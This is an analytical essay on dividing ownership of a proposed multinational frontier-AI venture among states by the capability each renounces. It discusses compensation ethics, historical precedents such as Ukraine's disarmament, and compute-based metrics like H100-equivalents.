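# Allocating shares in a joint AI venture by the frontier AI capability each state renounces

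## The joint venture and what a state would renounce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these systems today. Some writers on AI governance have proposed that states take over this work through a joint venture, an enterprise that several governments would own and that would develop frontier AI on their behalf. Such a venture would do little to reduce rivalry if other states kept building competing systems. One way to bring those states in is to set aside part of the ownership, called the reserved pool, for states that stop. The rule for dividing this pool is called a key, and a renunciation key gives each state a share in proportion to the capability it gives up. No published proposal appears to apply such a key in full, although there is some literature on most of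 its parts.

### What a state needs to build frontier AI

The main inputs to frontier AI capability are computing power, the manufacture of advanced chips, and researchers. Computing power, or compute, comes from the chips that train and run AI models. Researchers measure a model's training compute by counting the arithmetic operations used to train it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, with a single training run using tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity.

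Few firms can make the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This makes chips easier to count and withhold than most strategic goods.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) adds data and training methods to the list of inputs and stresses that each is worth little without the others. A state that gives up its chips therefore loses most of its capability for the moment, but if it keeps its researchers and their methods, it can recover that capability as soon as it finds new chips. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. So only a few states would have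 much to renounce.

### Income and votes

Plans for a state-backed venture already exist in outline. Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers on jointly developing artificial general intelligence, describes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, other countries would have real influence over a few decisions, and non-members would receive a broad share of the benefits.

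In that plan, benefit and control go to different parties. An ordinary company share usually carries both a right to a fraction of the profits the company pays out and a right to vote on how the company is run. The founders of a joint venture can separate these rights, so that a state receives, say, 10% of the profits paid out but has no votes.

A state that stops developing frontier AI loses the revenue its own industry might have earned. It also loses some of what Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Dividends can make up for the lost revenue but much less for the lost control, and votes may do only a little more if they cover few decisions. The leading state will presumably give away income more readily than votes, since votes could change the venture's safety rules or decide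 who may use its systems. An offer of "5% of the venture" therefore has no definite value until the founders specify which rights come with it.

### Why offer shares to a state that stops

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. They list equity in AI companies as one way to share financial proceeds, alongside cash transfers and a global development fund. In one version, a public body or group of governments acquires shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally.

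They discuss some altruistic motives for a frontier state to share, but they also give four geopolitical reasons. By sharing, the state can make benefits conditional on a country accepting safety standards, weaken other states' reasons to race, improve collective security (for instance by spreading defensive cyber tools), and win diplomatic partners.

A state that expects a credible payment may gain more from cutting its own AI investment than from joining a risky race it will probably lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a state gives itself a 5% chance of winning a prize worth $1,000 billion, and racing would cost it $30 billion. Its expected gain from racing is $20 billion. A share worth $25 billion is a better deal, but only if the state thinks its chance of receiving it is above 80%. This calculation leaves out the harm the state would suffer if a hostile rival won, which may be the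 main consideration for a great power.

Trust in the payment is as important as its size, and states have a poor record of keeping international promises. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. They also warn that a frontier state could break its promise after recipients had come to rely on it, or use the benefits to coerce them. Both dangers are worse for a state that has dismantled its own programme and has nothing to fall back on.

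Sharing could also intensify the race. Dennis and colleagues cite models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which tempts the laggard to compete. Shares avoid the direct form of this problem because they convey money, not technology. But a state can spend dividends on chips, so the offer works only together with a limit on what the state may keep. Belfield's preferred incentive, access to advanced chips, has a similar problem. It would supply the state with one of the inputs it was supposed to renounce, unless someone can ensure that the chips are used only to run models, not to train them.

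Dennis and colleagues leave open how to divide the proceeds, including whether all states should get equal shares of profits or equity, whether to allocate AI resources per head, and whether the least developed states should get more. A renunciation key follows none of these principles. A poor country with no frontier AI receives nothing from the reserved pool, however great its need. This is defensible if the venture aims only to end a race, but founders who also want to promote development would have to finance it from outside the pool.

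### Four acts of renunciation

"Renounce" can mean that a state destroys capability, caps it, converts it to permitted uses, or transfers it to the venture.

The plainest way for a state to renounce capability is to destroy it. The state can scrap chips, close a chip factory or delete the weights of its models, which are the numerical values that training produces. Replacing hardware takes time and money, but the researchers keep their knowledge.

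Under a cap, the state keeps its equipment but accepts a ceiling on what it develops. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several such proposals. Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ training operations for a joint international laboratory, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the limit at 10²⁴. On Belfield's figure, GPT-4 exceeded these ceilings by factors of 200 and 20, so either cap would keep national programmes far behind a model that OpenAI released in 2023. A fixed ceiling also loosens over time because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their threshold at least once a year.

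Conversion keeps the chips running but changes what they are used for, for example from training new models to weather forecasting or running approved models in hospitals. One of the Forethought papers supports a similarly selective approach, in which an international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, in particular the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. A state gives up the least through conversion and can reverse it most easily, since the same machines can go back to their old work. An agreement that gives credit for conversion needs a way to check how the chips are used. Dennis and colleagues mention that cloud providers could classify computing workloads to detect the training of high-risk models.

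In a transfer, a state hands its chips, models or staff to the venture. In one stage of Belfield's plan, for example, the remaining projects merge into the partnership. The state loses the use of these assets, as it would if it scrapped them, but the venture gains them, and investors normally receive shares for what they put in. A transfer is therefore both a contribution and a renunciation, and under a careless agreement the state would receive shares for it twice.

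### The renunciation key

The calculation needs a metric, meaning the quantity that stands for capability, such as compute or model performance. For each state, let B be its baseline, the level of capability from which the agreement counts its renunciation. Let K be its retained capability, the level it may keep after the agreement takes effect. Its renunciation R is the difference:

R = B − K

Let P be the reserved pool, as a fraction of the venture's total ownership. The state's share is then

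share = P × R ÷ (sum of all R)

where the sum runs over every renouncing state.

Suppose the founders reserve 20% of the venture for states that renounce capability, and two states do so. State X has a baseline of 100 units and retains 40, so its R is 60. State Y has a baseline of 30 and retains 10, so its R is 20, and the two sum to 80. State X receives 20% × 60 ÷ 80 = 15% of the venture, and State Y receives 20% × 20 ÷ 80 = 5%. State X gets three times as much even though it gave up only 60% of its capability and State Y gave up two thirds, because the key is based on the number of units renounced rather than the proportion.

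The shares do not depend on the unit, because counting in thousands of chips instead of single chips would shrink every R by the same factor. For the same reason, the key cannot determine how much the states renounce in total. If both states renounced half as much, 30 and 10 units, they would still receive 15% and 5%. If only one state renounced anything, it would receive the whole 20%, even for a single unit. The agreement must therefore set the permitted K, or a minimum R, by a separate rule.

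New members create a conflict of interest as well. If a third state joined with an R of 80 and the pool stayed at 20%, State X would fall to 7.5% and State Y to 2.5%. The venture wants more states to stop, whereas those already inside have a financial reason to keep newcomers out. (They may still want the newcomers in, if they fear them enough.)

In the same example, State Y could be paid twice for one asset. Suppose its 20 units are chips, it transfers them to the venture, and the founders grant it another 3% of the ownership in return, from outside the pool. State Y ends with 8%. If it had scrapped the chips, it would have lost the same capability but received only 5%. Some premium for the transfer is reasonable, because the venture gains equipment it would otherwise have had to buy. But if the 3% already reflects the full market price of the chips, State Y has in effect sold them, and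 the 5% pays for them again. The only losses left to compensate are those the price did not cover, such as the lost prospect of a national industry. The simplest safeguard is to count each asset once, as either a renunciation or a contribution. Deducting the payment for the asset from the compensation for renouncing it would be fairer but take more work.

The metric determines whether some acts count at all. Suppose a state converts all its chips to permitted uses. If the metric is compute available for frontier training, its K falls to zero and it earns the maximum, but if the metric is the number of chips in the country, its K still equals B and it earns nothing.

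### Where governments stood in November 2026

On 21 September 2026, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries issued a joint declaration initiated by Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories call for mandatory testing before companies deploy their models and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Allocating shares by the capability each state renounces would require such verification. But the signatories do not commit to giving up any capability, and the declaration does not address ownership or compensation. The United States and China did not take part, and the declaration does not explicitly call for a slowdown,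 as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up to the initiative on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), and experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms. On 9 November six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" on independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of failing systems. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

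In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a line for reporting incidents, according to official statements cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military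 decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these declarations and talks, as published or reported, offers ownership in return for renunciation. Meanwhile, governments are protecting or enlarging the AI capacity they have. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The European Union, a party to the September declaration, is planning seven large AI computing centres and mobilising about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Under a renunciation key, whether such capacity earned shares would depend on the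 date at which the agreement fixed B.

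## What the shares are meant to pay for

Before the founders choose a date for B, they need to know why they are paying. They may want to compensate a state for what it loses by stopping, to buy its consent, or to pay for the danger its programme posed to other countries. These aims lead to very different amounts, and a renunciation key mainly suits the first.

### Loss, consent and danger

In an invented example, State A runs a large, careful programme with 100 units of capability, and State B runs a small, reckless one with 10. Stopping would cost A $40 billion and B $4 billion, after allowing for the accidents each risks at home. A's programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would cost other countries $10,000 billion, so the expected harm to them is $10 billion. B's programme has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the same accident, so the expected harm is $100 billion.

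If the founders allocate shares according to losses, A receives ten times as much as B, but if they allocate them according to the danger removed, the ratio is reversed.

The price of consent is harder to calculate. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if both states sign. Suppose also that $30 billion of the $100 billion in harm expected from B would fall on A and $70 billion on the founders, while $1 billion of the $10 billion expected from A would fall on B and $9 billion on the founders. A loses $40 billion by stopping but gains $30 billion because B stops too, so it will sign for anything above $10 billion. B loses $4 billion and gains $1 billion, so it will sign for anything above $3 billion. The founders avoid $79 billion of expected harm and could get both signatures for little more than $13 billion, which leaves $66 billion to bargain over. If the three parties split this evenly,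 each gains $22 billion, and the founders pay A $32 billion and B $25 billion.

| What the founders pay for | State A | State B | A's part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | $40 billion | $4 billion | 91% |
| Consent, with an even split | $32 billion | $25 billion | 56% |
| Danger removed | $10 billion | $100 billion | 9% |

A renunciation key would give A 100 of every 110 units, or 91% of the pool, the same share it would get under payment for loss. The two methods give the same result here because the example makes each unit of capability worth $0.4 billion to either state, but real losses may not be proportional to the capability renounced.

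Paying for danger would reward B for being reckless. If B had taken as much care as A, its payment would be $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Also, nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident well enough to base the shares on it. Paying for danger has some appeal, since the founders want safety and most of it has to come from B, but they could respond to the danger in other ways, such as asking B to stop first.

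Consent is harder to ignore, because no one can force a sovereign state to sign. Even a key designed only to compensate for losses has to give each state enough to persuade it to join. B gets 9% of the pool, so it will refuse until the whole pool is worth $33 billion, although $13 billion would be enough if the founders could set each payment separately. The founders may therefore need a larger pool than the losses alone suggest, or a minimum share for small states.

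### The parts of a state's loss

A state that stops developing frontier AI may lose income, security, autonomy and the money it has already invested.

The income a state forgoes by renouncing frontier AI includes profits, wages and taxes. Only part of this is a loss, because the same engineers and machines can produce income elsewhere. The state can probably also keep using AI if the venture sells access.

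Renouncing the same number of units can bring a large security loss or none, depending on what rivals do. If they stop as well, a state may end up safer than before, as A does in the example by avoiding $30 billion of expected harm from B. If a rival dominates the venture, the state may feel exposed however many shares it holds.

Autonomy here is close to what Dennis and colleagues called technological self-determination. A state without its own programme depends on the venture for access, and the venture sets the prices and decides what the models may do. Guaranteed supply might restore more of the state's autonomy than votes in the venture would.

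Investment is easy to count twice. Say a data centre cost $10 billion to build and would earn $14 billion from frontier AI over its life, after running costs. If the agreement bars this use but the owner can earn $9 billion by renting the machines out for permitted work, the loss is $5 billion. Adding the $10 billion would be wrong, because that money bought the expected earnings. If the state had to scrap the centre, the loss would be the full $14 billion plus the cost of dismantling, minus the scrap value. A state that converts its chips to permitted work therefore loses much less than one that destroys them, even if both reduce K to zero.

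Income and investment grow roughly with the amount of capability a state has, so shares allocated per unit renounced can compensate for their loss, but security and autonomy probably don't grow this way. A state with ten computing clusters, each large enough to train a frontier model, keeps most of its independence if it gives up nine. A state with only one cluster loses all its independence by giving it up, yet would receive a ninth as many shares. It seems better to use shares to compensate states for lost income and investment, and to address security and autonomy through other terms of the agreement.

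### Companies and their governments

Companies do most frontier AI work, so much of the loss falls first on their shareholders and staff. If an agreement cost a company $20 billion in profits that its government would have taxed at 25%, the treasury would lose $5 billion and the shareholders, some of them perhaps abroad, would lose $15 billion. The state would bear the losses of security and autonomy.

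The company may have a claim against its own government. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay at least when it seizes land or buildings (Huber 2019). Owners have tried to extend this to regulations that only reduce their property's value. By this reasoning, a company whose data centre passes to the venture would have a stronger claim than one whose government caps the size of its training runs.

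Even so, the venture would do better to issue the shares to the state. A government can bind everyone on its territory, whereas a company can promise only that it will stop. The company's researchers could leave and start another one, which the venture would also have to buy out. A government can also settle its companies' claims under its own law, so the other members of the venture would not need to learn that law.

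The government could keep the dividends and leave the owners with the loss, which would give them a strong reason to move their chips and staff to a country outside the agreement. One remedy is to give the company a right to dividends up to its proven loss, while the state holds the votes and receives any remaining income. A private firm would then have no say over the venture's safety rules. Whatever the company receives should come out of the state's allocation, because otherwise the venture would compensate for the same lost profits twice.

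When states give up a data centre that a foreign company owns, the host state loses taxes and jobs, while the company's home state loses most of the profits. Both states could claim credit for the same chips, so the agreement would have to credit each chip to one of them or fix a split.

Companies will also press for generous terms. Huber observes that the targets of environmental regulation have often shaped it in their own interests, and suggests that over-generous relief lies behind some of that regulation's worst mistakes. The best-known case is the Clean Air Act, the American air pollution law, which favoured existing coal-fired power plants. A government claiming shares on behalf of its industry would have little reason to resist this pressure, because the other members of the venture would bear the cost.

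### Ukraine's uranium

Governments have bargained over giving up dangerous capability before. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine were the world's third largest arsenal. Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* lists four questions that Ukraine's government wanted answered before giving them up: what would protect the country afterwards, how it would receive the value of the uranium in the warheads, who would pay to dismantle the missiles and silos, and under what conditions the work would take place.

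The January 1994 settlement between the United States, Ukraine and Russia dealt with these matters separately. Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) promised compensation for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads. Under its annex, Russia would supply Ukraine with reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia for dismantling in the same period. To get this started, the United States would advance Russia $60 million and deduct it from later payments under a contract to buy Russian uranium. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. Ukraine received security assurances about its borders and independence, but these failed to protect it when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022.

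The opening exchange gave Ukraine at most half a ton of reactor fuel uranium per warhead, for about a tenth of the arsenal. The uranium in the warheads had a commercial value because it could be diluted and burned in power stations. Their power to deter an invasion had no market price, and the three governments avoided having to agree on one by basing the payment on the uranium. Two warheads with the same uranium content would in principle bring Ukraine the same amount of fuel, even if one was a more useful weapon.

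A venture could treat AI similarly, using shares to cover the market value of chips and leaving security to other commitments. The comparison is imperfect because Russia received the uranium in return for the fuel, so the exchange was closer to a transfer of capability than to its destruction.

The fuel alone would probably not have secured Ukraine's agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* (2022), Ukraine's government had claimed ownership of the warheads, and 162 Ukrainian politicians backed 13 preconditions in April 1993 for ratifying START, the treaty on reducing strategic weapons. They demanded security assurances, foreign aid and compensation for the nuclear material, and would have dismantled only 42% of the warheads. Pifer thinks the talks eventually succeeded partly because the deal met the minimum requirements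 of all three governments. He also suspects that Washington's early fixation on the weapons made some Ukrainians see them as a more valuable bargaining chip. If founders let a state see how much they fear its programme, it might likewise demand more for its consent.

The 1994 wording left room for dispute over the tactical warheads, the shorter-range weapons that Ukraine had sent to Russia earlier. A White House fact sheet, *Removal of Nuclear Warheads from Ukraine* (1996), gives their number as some 2,500, compared with about 1,900 strategic warheads still in Ukraine at the time of signing. The 1994 statement recognised the importance of compensation for uranium in warheads "located on their territories", and the fact sheet mentions reactor fuel only for the strategic ones. If the payment was for Ukraine's loss, Ukraine had as good a claim for the tactical warheads, which also contained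 valuable material, but if it was meant to secure Ukraine's consent, Russia had no need to pay for weapons it already held. States that cut back their AI programmes before an agreement could face the same dispute over whether they should be compensated for what they had already given up.

### Nozick on paying people to stop

The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked what people owe to someone whom they forbid to take risks. His example in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Banning him from driving makes everyone else safer, but it puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, partly because he would have to pay for taxis. Nozick holds that the people made safer must compensate him for this disadvantage.

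Under Nozick's principle of compensation, a person has a claim only if a ban leaves him at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation, not merely worse off than he would otherwise have been. Someone who tries to play Russian roulette on another person is owed nothing when the intended victim stops him. A factory owner is also owed nothing when his neighbors stop him from using an efficient but very risky process. He makes less money than he would have, but he can still earn his living in safer ways, as others do.

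On this test, most frontier AI programmes look more like the factory than the car. Few states have one, so a state that gives up its programme is left in the same position as nearly all the others. The founders would owe it little unless the lack of advanced AI put its people at a serious disadvantage, for example because the venture refused to supply its hospitals. The result depends heavily on how one describes the activity, as Nozick admits of his own examples. Training the largest models is unusual, but it could also be described as developing new technology, which every state does.

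His examples also differ from a joint venture. The factory's neighbours want only to be safe, whereas the founders of a venture would get rid of a competitor and then carry on the same kind of work themselves, presumably with better safeguards. If the neighbours likewise closed the factory and opened their own, the first factory's owner would have a better case for a share of the profits than Nozick's principle gives him.

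Nozick also limits what someone may charge for not doing something. A man who really wants to put up an ugly building on his own land may sell his neighbour a promise not to build it. If he drew up the plan only to sell that promise, the neighbour who buys it is no better off than if the man had never existed. Nozick puts blackmail and protection rackets in the same class. Someone who sells his silence may charge for what he gives up by keeping quiet, such as the extra royalties an author would have earned by printing a secret, but not the most the victim would pay.

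On this view, State B could ask for at most the $4 billion it gives up, not the $25 billion it might get by bargaining or the $100 billion that removing the danger it poses is worth to others. A state that started a programme only to be paid for closing it could ask for nothing. But a state that hands over its chips gives the venture something useful and may charge for them like any other seller.

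All this supports payment for loss over the alternatives, but it does not settle what a state will accept. Nozick discusses cases where someone may rightfully impose a ban. No government or international body has a generally accepted right to ban AI development in other countries, so a state that wants $25 billion can refuse to sign for $4 billion.

### Rewarding those who already have capability

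A renunciation key gives the largest shares to the states that have built the most frontier AI capability. This is similar to grandfathering in climate negotiations, where those who emitted more in the past receive larger rights to emit in future. An emission right lets its holder carry on, while a share pays a state to stop. But both base claims on existing holdings, and the arguments about whether grandfathering is justified carry over fairly well to renunciation keys.

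Grandfathering is common, though philosophers have mostly thought it unjust. In the first three years of the European Union's carbon market, governments had to give businesses at least 95% of their allowances free (Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*).

Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, is an exception. He starts from John Locke's idea that people may take land from a commons if they waste nothing and leave enough, and as good, for others. Early industrial countries used the atmosphere this way while it still had ample room for their emissions. Once the room ran out, everyone had to cut back, but Bovens thinks the cuts should partly respect investments made while the emissions were still harmless. He compares this to fishing quotas. When stocks fall, the European Union takes account of how much each economy depends on fishing instead of giving every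 country the same catch per person.

For AI, this would favour investments made before national programmes became a danger to other countries. Governments would find it hard to agree on when that happened, since some will say it has not happened yet and others that it happened years ago. Bovens goes by when an activity became harmful, whether or not anyone knew it at the time. A state that did not know of the danger would not be to blame, but the investments it made after that point would still not count.

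A further difficulty is that people made AI capability rather than finding it in a commons. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, argues that even fossil fuels became resources only because certain societies learned to use them, and he bases the claim to future use on that act of creation. His argument is arguably more convincing for AI models than for coal, although companies trained the models on text that people all over the world wrote.

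Simon Caney, whom Kamminga quotes, objects that grandfathering would keep people in developing countries poor and would pay polluters for the behaviour that caused the problem. The second objection is also a strong one against AI shares, because the states with the largest claims would be those that did most to start the race, and they would be paid for ending it.

Bovens accepts much of this. He says it would border on moral madness to tell India and the United States that their emission rights will stay at a ratio of 1 to 100 because their emissions were once at that ratio. He would weigh past investment against responsibility for harm, the needs of the poor, their room to develop and the avoidance of waste. He also thinks the claim based on past investment weakens as later generations inherit it. On his account, existing capability is a reason to give a state a larger share, though not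 in strict proportion.

Knight reaches a similar position because he thinks people who rely on high emissions suffer more from a drastic cut. He rejects Bovens's starting point because latecomers and future generations never had the chance to acquire anything. In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2013) he imagines two equally rich countries that emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their combined total to 10. Equal rights would halve the first country's emissions and leave the second's unchanged. He suggests something like 6 and 4 tonnes, whereas a strictly proportional rule would give about 6.7 and 3.3.

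By the same reasoning, a state whose industries already depend on its frontier AI would get a larger share than a state with the same number of idle chips, because the first state would have more to rebuild. Under a key that counts only chips, both would get the same share.

Knight also discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that it is embarrassing for a theory of equality to compensate people for expensive tastes they cultivated on purpose. Knight replies that many high emitters acquired their habits before anyone understood climate change well. This excuse is weaker for AI programmes that governments are enlarging now. The European Union, which backed the September declaration while planning new AI computing centres, could hardly claim later that it had known of no danger. Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, relies on a similar excuse. As Kamminga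 summarises him, advanced economies had the bad luck to learn about global warming when they already depended on fossil fuels, and so deserve time to adjust. That argument would justify a payment for a transitional period but not a permanent stake in a company.

There is also a practical objection. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review by economists and other scholars, finds that the practice removes the incentive to cut back before regulation arrives. A state that had held back its AI programme out of caution would have less to renounce, and so would receive less, than one that had raced ahead. Some states might even build capability in order to sell it. But the review also finds that grandfathering is sometimes the only mechanism available, and this may be true of AI, because the states with the most to renounce are the ones whose agreement matters most.

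Bovens compares concessions of this kind to negotiating with the Mafia, and Knight compares them to paying protection money. Conceding may be right if it prevents something worse, but that does not make the demand fair. A founder could defend the renunciation key on these grounds. That defence would be more honest than claiming that the largest AI powers had earned their shares.

### States that never built anything

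A state that has never developed frontier AI has an R of zero, so its share is also zero. If the pool is meant to compensate for losses, this seems right, because the state has lost nothing. It also becomes safer when others stop.

This reply works only if the state remains free to develop AI later. If the agreement bars it from doing so, it gives up an opportunity. If it has a 2% chance of one day building a programme worth $50 billion, that chance is worth $1 billion, which is small beside State A's loss. But a hundred such states would together give up $100 billion, more than twice the combined losses of A and B. However, any government can claim it would have built something, and no inspector can check. A key based on existing capability leaves these claims out for the practical, not moral, reason that they cannot be measured.

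How much the lost opportunity matters depends on what a state can do without it. Bovens contrasts emission rights with licences for boats on a crowded lake. Newcomers who cannot get a boat licence miss a pleasant hobby and can find another, but countries without emission rights, when industry ran on fossil fuels, would miss nearly everything that makes a country prosperous. Frontier AI would be more like the boat licence if the venture sold its services to all countries on similar terms. If it kept the best systems for its members, exclusion could be as serious as being unable to industrialise. Even Nozick's narrow principle might then support a payment, because the excluded states would be disadvantaged compared with what had become normal.

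Climate treaties already address this kind of concern. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (Moellendorf, 2009) argues that the United Nations climate convention's norms on sustainable development and the fair distribution of responsibilities tightly limit which later agreements are acceptable. The treaty that sets up the venture could contain similar norms.

States without frontier AI capability also have some bargaining power. A company could escape the agreement by moving its chips to a country that had not signed, so the founders need signatures from more than the current AI powers. They could offer every signatory a minimum share or guaranteed access to the venture's systems. Access would answer the objection more directly, because these states have most reason to fear being cut off from the technology, and a small dividend would not make up for that.

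## Measuring computing power and chip manufacture

Shares can compensate a state for lost income and investment only if the members agree on how much capability it gave up. They need a metric that meets four conditions. A state with a higher score should be able to build better frontier models. Other states should be able to check the score. The state should be able to give up whatever the metric counts, and it should not be able to raise its score easily without becoming more capable. Public spending on AI, for instance, fails the last condition because a government could relabel its existing budgets.

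Computing power and chip manufacture are fairly easy to check, since inspectors can visit data centres and factories. Compute also tracks the frontier well over time, as developers have trained their best models on ever larger clusters of chips, but it is less closely linked to any one developer's capability. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together, notes that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers, while DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close with less money. Compute is therefore a better measure of a state's potential to build frontier AI than of its existing capability.

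### A common unit for chips

A simple count treats a worn-out chip and the newest model alike, so analysts usually convert all chips into a common unit based on Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI, compares how many operations each chip can perform per second at its peak:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (operations per second of the chip ÷ operations per second of an H100)

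*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model agreement for preventing the development of superintelligence, puts the H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, according to Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, so one B200 counts as 2,250 ÷ 990 = 2.27 H100s. By this calculation, a cluster of 131,072 B200s that Oracle had planned comes to about 298,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lists it at 300,000.

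These speeds are for 16-bit numbers. Chips can also calculate with less precise 8-bit numbers, and the H100 and B200 both do so twice as fast, so the ratio between them stays the same. But some chips are no faster with 8-bit numbers. Such a chip would count for twice as much under the draft treaty, which uses 16-bit speeds, as under Epoch's method, which uses 8-bit speeds. A state with many of these chips would have a reason to argue for the 16-bit unit.

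Chip counts, electrical power and cost are simpler to explain than H100-equivalents, but they rank the same hardware differently. The table compares Oracle's planned cluster with the American company xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis and with the stock of H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes Colossus. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the number of H20s, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives their cost.

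| | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Oracle's planned B200 cluster | 131,072 | 300,000 | 262 MW | $6.6 billion |
| H20s sold to China | 1.5 million | 220,000 | – | $18 billion |

Oracle's cluster has the fewest chips and the lowest cost but the most computing power. China's H20s are the most numerous and cost the most, but they provide only a little more computing power than Colossus. A state that wanted more shares could exploit any of the simpler metrics by buying many cheap chips if the key counted chips, running inefficient ones if it counted electric power, or overpaying a friendly supplier if it counted cost.

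H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, but a chip answering users' questions also has to move data quickly in and out of its memory. The B200 moves 8 terabytes per second and the H100 moves 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running models, even though it counts as 15% of an H100 in the conversion. Epoch AI now publishes a separate index for running models. Its *AI chips* reports that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Arithmetic speed is probably still the better measure for a key meant to compensate states for renouncing frontier development, since it matters most in training.

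### Location, ownership and use

Chips in one country may belong to a company from a second and serve a customer from a third. ChinaTalk mentions a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, a key based on location would credit Malaysia, one based on ownership would credit the United States, and one based on use would credit China.

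Rental chains can be longer. Epoch's list describes a cluster in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle would lease from the owner and sublease to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All these companies are American, so the national total stays the same, but inspectors would need to see several private contracts to find out who uses the chips.

The choice greatly affects China's total. ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000 itself. It estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million more in data centres abroad.

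| Basis | What counts | China's total, in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location, without smuggled chips | Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million |
| Location | All chips in China | 1.8 million |
| Ownership | Chips in China and any that Chinese companies own abroad | 1.8 to 2.8 million |
| Use | Chips in China and all that Chinese companies can use abroad | 2.8 million |

The United States has a large share of the world's AI compute if measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71% at the end of 2025, though some of that compute is in other countries. The US share is much lower if one counts only the compute that frontier developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million,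 Meta's AI laboratory at 1 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world total, which ChinaTalk, citing Epoch, gives as 20 million. Much of the rest runs other services, such as the systems that choose advertisements for Google and Meta.

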